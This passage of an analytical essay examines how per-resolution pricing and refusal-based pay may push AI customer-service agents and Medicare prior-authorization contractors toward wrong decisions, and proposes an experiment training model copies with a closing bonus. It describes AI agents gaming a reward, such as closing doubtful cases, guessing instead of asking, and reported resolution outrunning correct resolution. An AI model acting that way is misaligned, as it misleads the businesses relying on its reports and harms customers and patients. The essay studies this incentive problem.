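| Reported resolution rises faster than correct resolution | GPT-4o reached more goals and broke more rules | The urgent tasks were also harder to do within the rules |
| Audits of both outcomes reduce the harm | None | – |

A proper test would vary only the speed reward. Researchers would train identical copies of one model on the same refund requests, with the same instructions and the same generous limit on steps. Half the requests would be valid, and the researchers would know which because they would have written the records themselves. The agent would see the decisive records only if it asked for them.

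Each copy would earn 1 point for a correct decision, lose 9 for a wrong one and get nothing for escalating. It would also earn a bonus, b, for every case it closed, right or wrong. Closing a case has a higher expected score than escalating it when the copy's confidence is above (9 − b)/10. One group would get no bonus, which puts that threshold at 90 percent. A bonus of 1 lowers it to 80 percent and a bonus of 4 to 50 percent. A separate set of copies would lose points for each step instead of earning a bonus, because a penalty per step could affect the search for evidence differently from a bonus for closing.

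The researchers would then test every copy on new requests, without mentioning time. They would count wrong grants and wrong refusals separately, because the usual measure, the share of correct answers, would not show a shift from one error to the other. They would also count escalations and requests for documents, and compare the agent's confidence with its accuracy.

To test whether the agents favor the easiest outcome, the researchers would make refusing take five steps and approving take one in half of the training runs, and reverse this in the other half. If the extra errors shifted toward whichever outcome took fewer steps, the amount of work would be the cause. The researchers would also need to reverse the default outcome in a similar way. Otherwise, they could mistake an agent that fell back on the default because it ran out of evidence for one that was avoiding work.

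The experiment could also show, more cleanly than any study of examiners or judges, whether a hurried agent gathers too little evidence or lowers its threshold for approval. After training, the researchers would give the files that a hurried agent had gathered to an agent trained without the bonus, and ask it to approve or refuse each request. If this unhurried agent made many more errors with those files than with its own, the hurried agent had gathered too little evidence. The researchers would also give the hurried agent the complete files. If it still approved more requests of both kinds than the unhurried agent did, its threshold had fallen.

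Researchers could subject more copies of the model to audits that detect only wrong grants, only wrong refusals, or both equally often. They could also give some of the trained copies an urgent prompt or a real time limit to test whether the three treatments worsen one another's effects.

The number of test cases is manageable. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in wrong grants from 10 to 13 percent, the researchers would need about 1,800 invalid requests for each level of the bonus. They would need a similar number of valid requests to detect the same change in wrong refusals. They would also need to repeat the training several times at each level, since models trained with the same reward can behave differently by chance. Tsvilodub and colleagues have already trained four models under three rewards, so the main new work would be writing realistic cases with known answers.

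## AI agents in use that are paid or judged by cases resolved

Many businesses already buy customer-service agents at a price per resolved conversation. The money goes to the vendor, so it affects the agent only through how the vendor trains, configures or selects it. Vendors publish exact definitions of a resolved conversation, but they rarely publish how many resolved conversations gave the customer a wrong answer. Health coverage has a similar gap, because insurers report how many requests they refuse and critics report complaints, but neither measures how often insurers decide wrongly.

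### When silence counts as success

Intercom, a software company, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. According to Fin's pricing page, 24 hours without a reply after the last answer is enough. Intercom also charges for a customer who leaves in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. A resolved phone call costs $1.99, and a call counts as resolved if the line disconnects for any reason after the caller has received an answer.

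Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but not if the customer complains somewhere else or gives up. It also charges when a customer asks for a person but doesn't supply details that the business has set Fin to collect first, because that conversation counts as resolved.

Intercom earns nothing when a customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question from Fin, because Fin hasn't given an answer. Suppose 1,000 customers send vague requests and 150 of them will leave after Fin's first message, whatever it contains. Intercom would earn $148.50 from those 150 customers if Fin guessed at an answer, and nothing if it asked what they meant. The prediction that rewarding speed reduces requests for information is based on this incentive. Intercom's terms don't show that it has tuned Fin to guess, and asking first might resolve more of the other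 850 conversations.

A good argument for paying per resolution is that a vendor that charges for every message earns as much from useless answers as from useful ones, while Intercom earns nothing when a customer insists on talking to a person. Businesses can also look up each conversation they paid for, so they could ask a random sample of silent customers whether the problem was solved, though the pricing terms don't require this.

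Zendesk, a competitor, adds a check. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfied the request. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained". This is stricter than treating silence alone as a resolution, but the model reads only the text. If an agent wrote that a refund was on its way and the refund never arrived, the request would still look satisfied.

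Zendesk loosened its headline figure, the automated resolution rate, in May 2026. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the rate used to include only verified conversations and now also includes contained ones. Zendesk told businesses that they might see the rate rise.

To see how much the definition of "resolved" matters, suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and passes 300 to a person. Of the other 700 customers, 250 say the answer helped and 450 stop replying. The language model counts 500 of the 700 conversations as resolved. If the business phoned the 450 customers who stopped replying, it would find that 150 still had their problem.

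| What counts as resolved | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms it | 250 | 25% |
| Zendesk's rate before May 18, 2026 | 500 | 50% |
| Zendesk's rate since then, or any rule that counts silence | 700 | 70% |
| The agent solved the problem | 550 | 55% |

Suppose the business makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and 100 of the 300 customers who would have used it give up instead. The rate that counts silence as a resolution rises from 70 to 80 percent, although the agent has solved no more problems. At Intercom's price, the business would also pay $99 more.

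Slow replies from human staff could also once inflate Zendesk's count of resolved cases. Under its earlier rules, Zendesk counted some automatic replies as resolutions if neither the customer nor the staff had written anything for 72 hours, so a request still waiting in the queue could count as resolved. In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one business reported checking 100 tickets and finding that about 30 had not been resolved. It said staff might take more than 72 hours to reply in peak season. This is only one business's count, but vendors' own figures leave out this kind of check.

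In May 2026, Zendesk stopped charging for these replies when its automatic sorting of requests triggered them. It presented the change as part of clearer reporting and didn't mention poor service. Zendesk (2026) now advertises prices based only on outcomes it "verifiably resolves", a claim that is true of its bills but no longer of its headline rate.

Vendors can also charge more for one outcome than another. Intercom charges $9.99 for each sales prospect Fin rates as worth pursuing and $0.99 for each one it rejects. Indian loan officers who earned money only for approvals approved more bad loans. The damage from Fin's pricing is probably limited, because the salespeople who receive poor prospects will soon notice.

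### Medicare contractors paid for refusals

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, has traditionally let doctors perform most procedures without asking first. Since January 2026, a six-year trial called WISeR has required doctors in six states to request approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, or face a review before Medicare pays. Technology companies use AI to help decide the requests. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that GAO reviewed the program's launch document and found in May that it in effect lets these companies decide some Medicare claims.

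Companies in the WISeR model earn nothing for approving a request. For a refusal that stands, the *WISeR Model Participant Guide* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets their pay at 25 percent of what Medicare would typically have spent. Before calculating that share, CMS reduces the spending figure to account for requests that its regular contractors would have refused anyway. If a procedure typically costs Medicare $10,000 and the reduction is 3 percent, the company earns $2,425 for a refusal that stands.

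CMS then adjusts the pay for quality, using measures that include accuracy and timeliness. A company that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points gets full pay, and one that earns less than 60 percent loses a tenth of its pay. In the example, that cut lowers the pay from $2,425 to about $2,183. A company could make up the loss by refusing 11 percent more requests, as long as the extra refusals were not overturned.

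The company earns nothing from a refusal that is overturned, and CMS takes back any money it has already paid for it. But the company wouldn't have earned anything by approving the request either, so if it refuses wrongly and gets caught, it loses only the work it put into the case and perhaps some quality points. If it wrongly refuses 100 requests for the $10,000 procedure and doctors get 60 of the refusals reversed, it still collects $97,000 for the other 40. The company makes money when a doctor gives up, much as Intercom does when a customer stops replying.

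CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* also requires a clinician to review every refusal. The company gets one payment per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it pays for each new review, so it has some reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS can also withhold all pay or remove a company from the program. These penalties could matter much more than the 10 percent adjustment, if CMS uses them.

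The clinician requirement also makes refusing a case more work than approving it. CMS explained in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) that it had chosen some services because software could approve them with less manual review. The conjecture that hurried decision-makers choose the easiest outcome likely to survive review therefore implies more approvals in WISeR. But refusals earn the money, and with thousands of dollars at stake per case, that incentive should have the stronger effect and lead to more refusals.

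CMS audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules and describes the process in a Data Reporting Guide, which EFF, a digital-rights group, has published. But CMS has not released comprehensive results, as lawmakers complained in a June letter (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for the program. CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, and unnecessary surgery can injure patients. An independent evaluation of an earlier approval requirement, for routine ambulance trips, found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. That result is reassuring about asking doctors to get approval first, but it provides little evidence about using AI or paying reviewers for refusals, since CMS calls WISeR's payment method novel. CMS also cites a forecast that AI could automate 50 to 75 percent of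 the manual work in such reviews, but there is no matching forecast of errors.

### The first months of WISeR

EFF sued CMS in March for records about the program. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) wrote for EFF that about 1,000 pages of these records showed widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes similar complaints from doctors and patients.

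The records show the delays most clearly. Companies are supposed to decide within three days, but in February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that no decision letters had gone out. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a compressed start. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

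A measured deadline and an automated process didn't guarantee speed. Some of the problems were probably temporary, because the CMS letters cover only the first three months.

There is much less evidence on wrong refusals. CMS wrote to Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, about "denial patterns that raise questions". That wording is not a finding that any refusal was wrong, and Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

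Later refusal rates will also be hard to interpret. From July 2026, the companies could exempt doctors from sending requests if those doctors had already made at least ten and had at least 90 percent of them approved. Once these doctors stop sending requests, the remaining requests will come from doctors with lower approval rates or few past requests. The refusal rate could then rise even if every company applied the same standard as before.

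### Allegations and appeals

EFF's complaint alleges that WISeR approves a far smaller share of requests in Texas than the roughly 92 percent that private Medicare plans approve, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence that WISeR is making wrong decisions. CMS chose services for WISeR that it suspected were often wasteful, so even a perfect reviewer would probably refuse more of them. The lawsuit won't settle whether WISeR's decisions are wrong, because it seeks records, which a court can order CMS to release without deciding whether any patient's request qualified.

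Private insurers have used automated reviews for longer. *Expose the Heist*, from CEPR, a think tank that opposes WISeR, summarizes a 2024 US Senate subcommittee report on UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The subcommittee found that all three refused requests for care after a hospital stay disproportionately often. It also found that UnitedHealthcare praised its machine-assisted reviews in internal documents, and that CVS began using an AI program in 2021 to cover less of this care. These findings come from company documents, so they are stronger evidence than a plaintiff's allegations. But a high refusal rate alongside automation doesn't show how many refusals were wrong or whether the software caused them.

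Appeals look more informative. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that private Medicare plans refused 12 percent of standard requests. Patients and doctors rarely appealed, but they won 67 percent of the appeals they made.

A 67 percent success rate on appeal doesn't mean that 67 percent of refusals were wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 100 people appeal and 67 win. If every appeal is decided correctly, the number of wrong refusals could still be anywhere from 67 to 967, because nobody has reviewed the 900 refusals that weren't appealed. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true share is probably below 67 percent, but the appeal results don't show how far below. The insurer could estimate it by having independent doctors decide a random sample of the 900 again.

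### Five predictions against the record

| System | Outcome that earns money | Who bears a wrong decision | Check on a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin | An answer followed by thanks or silence | The customer, then the business | None required; a business can do its own |
| Zendesk's agents | A silent conversation that a language model approves | The customer, then the business | The model reads the text, but nobody has to ask the customer |
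| WISeR | A refusal that stands | The patient after a wrong refusal; Medicare, and sometimes the patient, after a wrong approval | CMS audits decisions but has published no error rates |

The evidence best supports the prediction that reported resolution will rise faster than correct resolution. Zendesk's rate could go up in May 2026 without any agent answering questions better, because the company changed what it counted. This supports a slightly different claim, though, since the prediction was about agents that close doubtful cases to earn a reward.

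Vendors' terms create an incentive to escalate less and ask fewer questions, but they don't show that agents respond to it. Fin's default settings work against this incentive by passing frustrated customers to a person at no charge. An agent's behavior can therefore differ from what its vendor's prices encourage, at least where the vendor worries about losing the business as a customer.

Neither the vendors nor CMS reports errors by case difficulty, so no published work tests whether the harm is greatest in hard cases. The prediction that auditing both outcomes reduces the harm also can't be tested until CMS publishes its audits.

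WISeR could be a good test of whether errors depend on how much a refusal pays or on how carefully the companies examine a request. The 25 percent share is the same for every service, so refusing a $20,000 procedure earns about a hundred times as much as refusing a $200 one. Independent doctors could re-decide random samples of expensive and inexpensive requests without knowing what the company had decided. If pay lowers the companies' threshold for refusing, they should wrongly refuse more of the expensive requests and wrongly approve fewer of them. If the companies only examine expensive requests more carefully, both kinds of error should be rarer among those requests.
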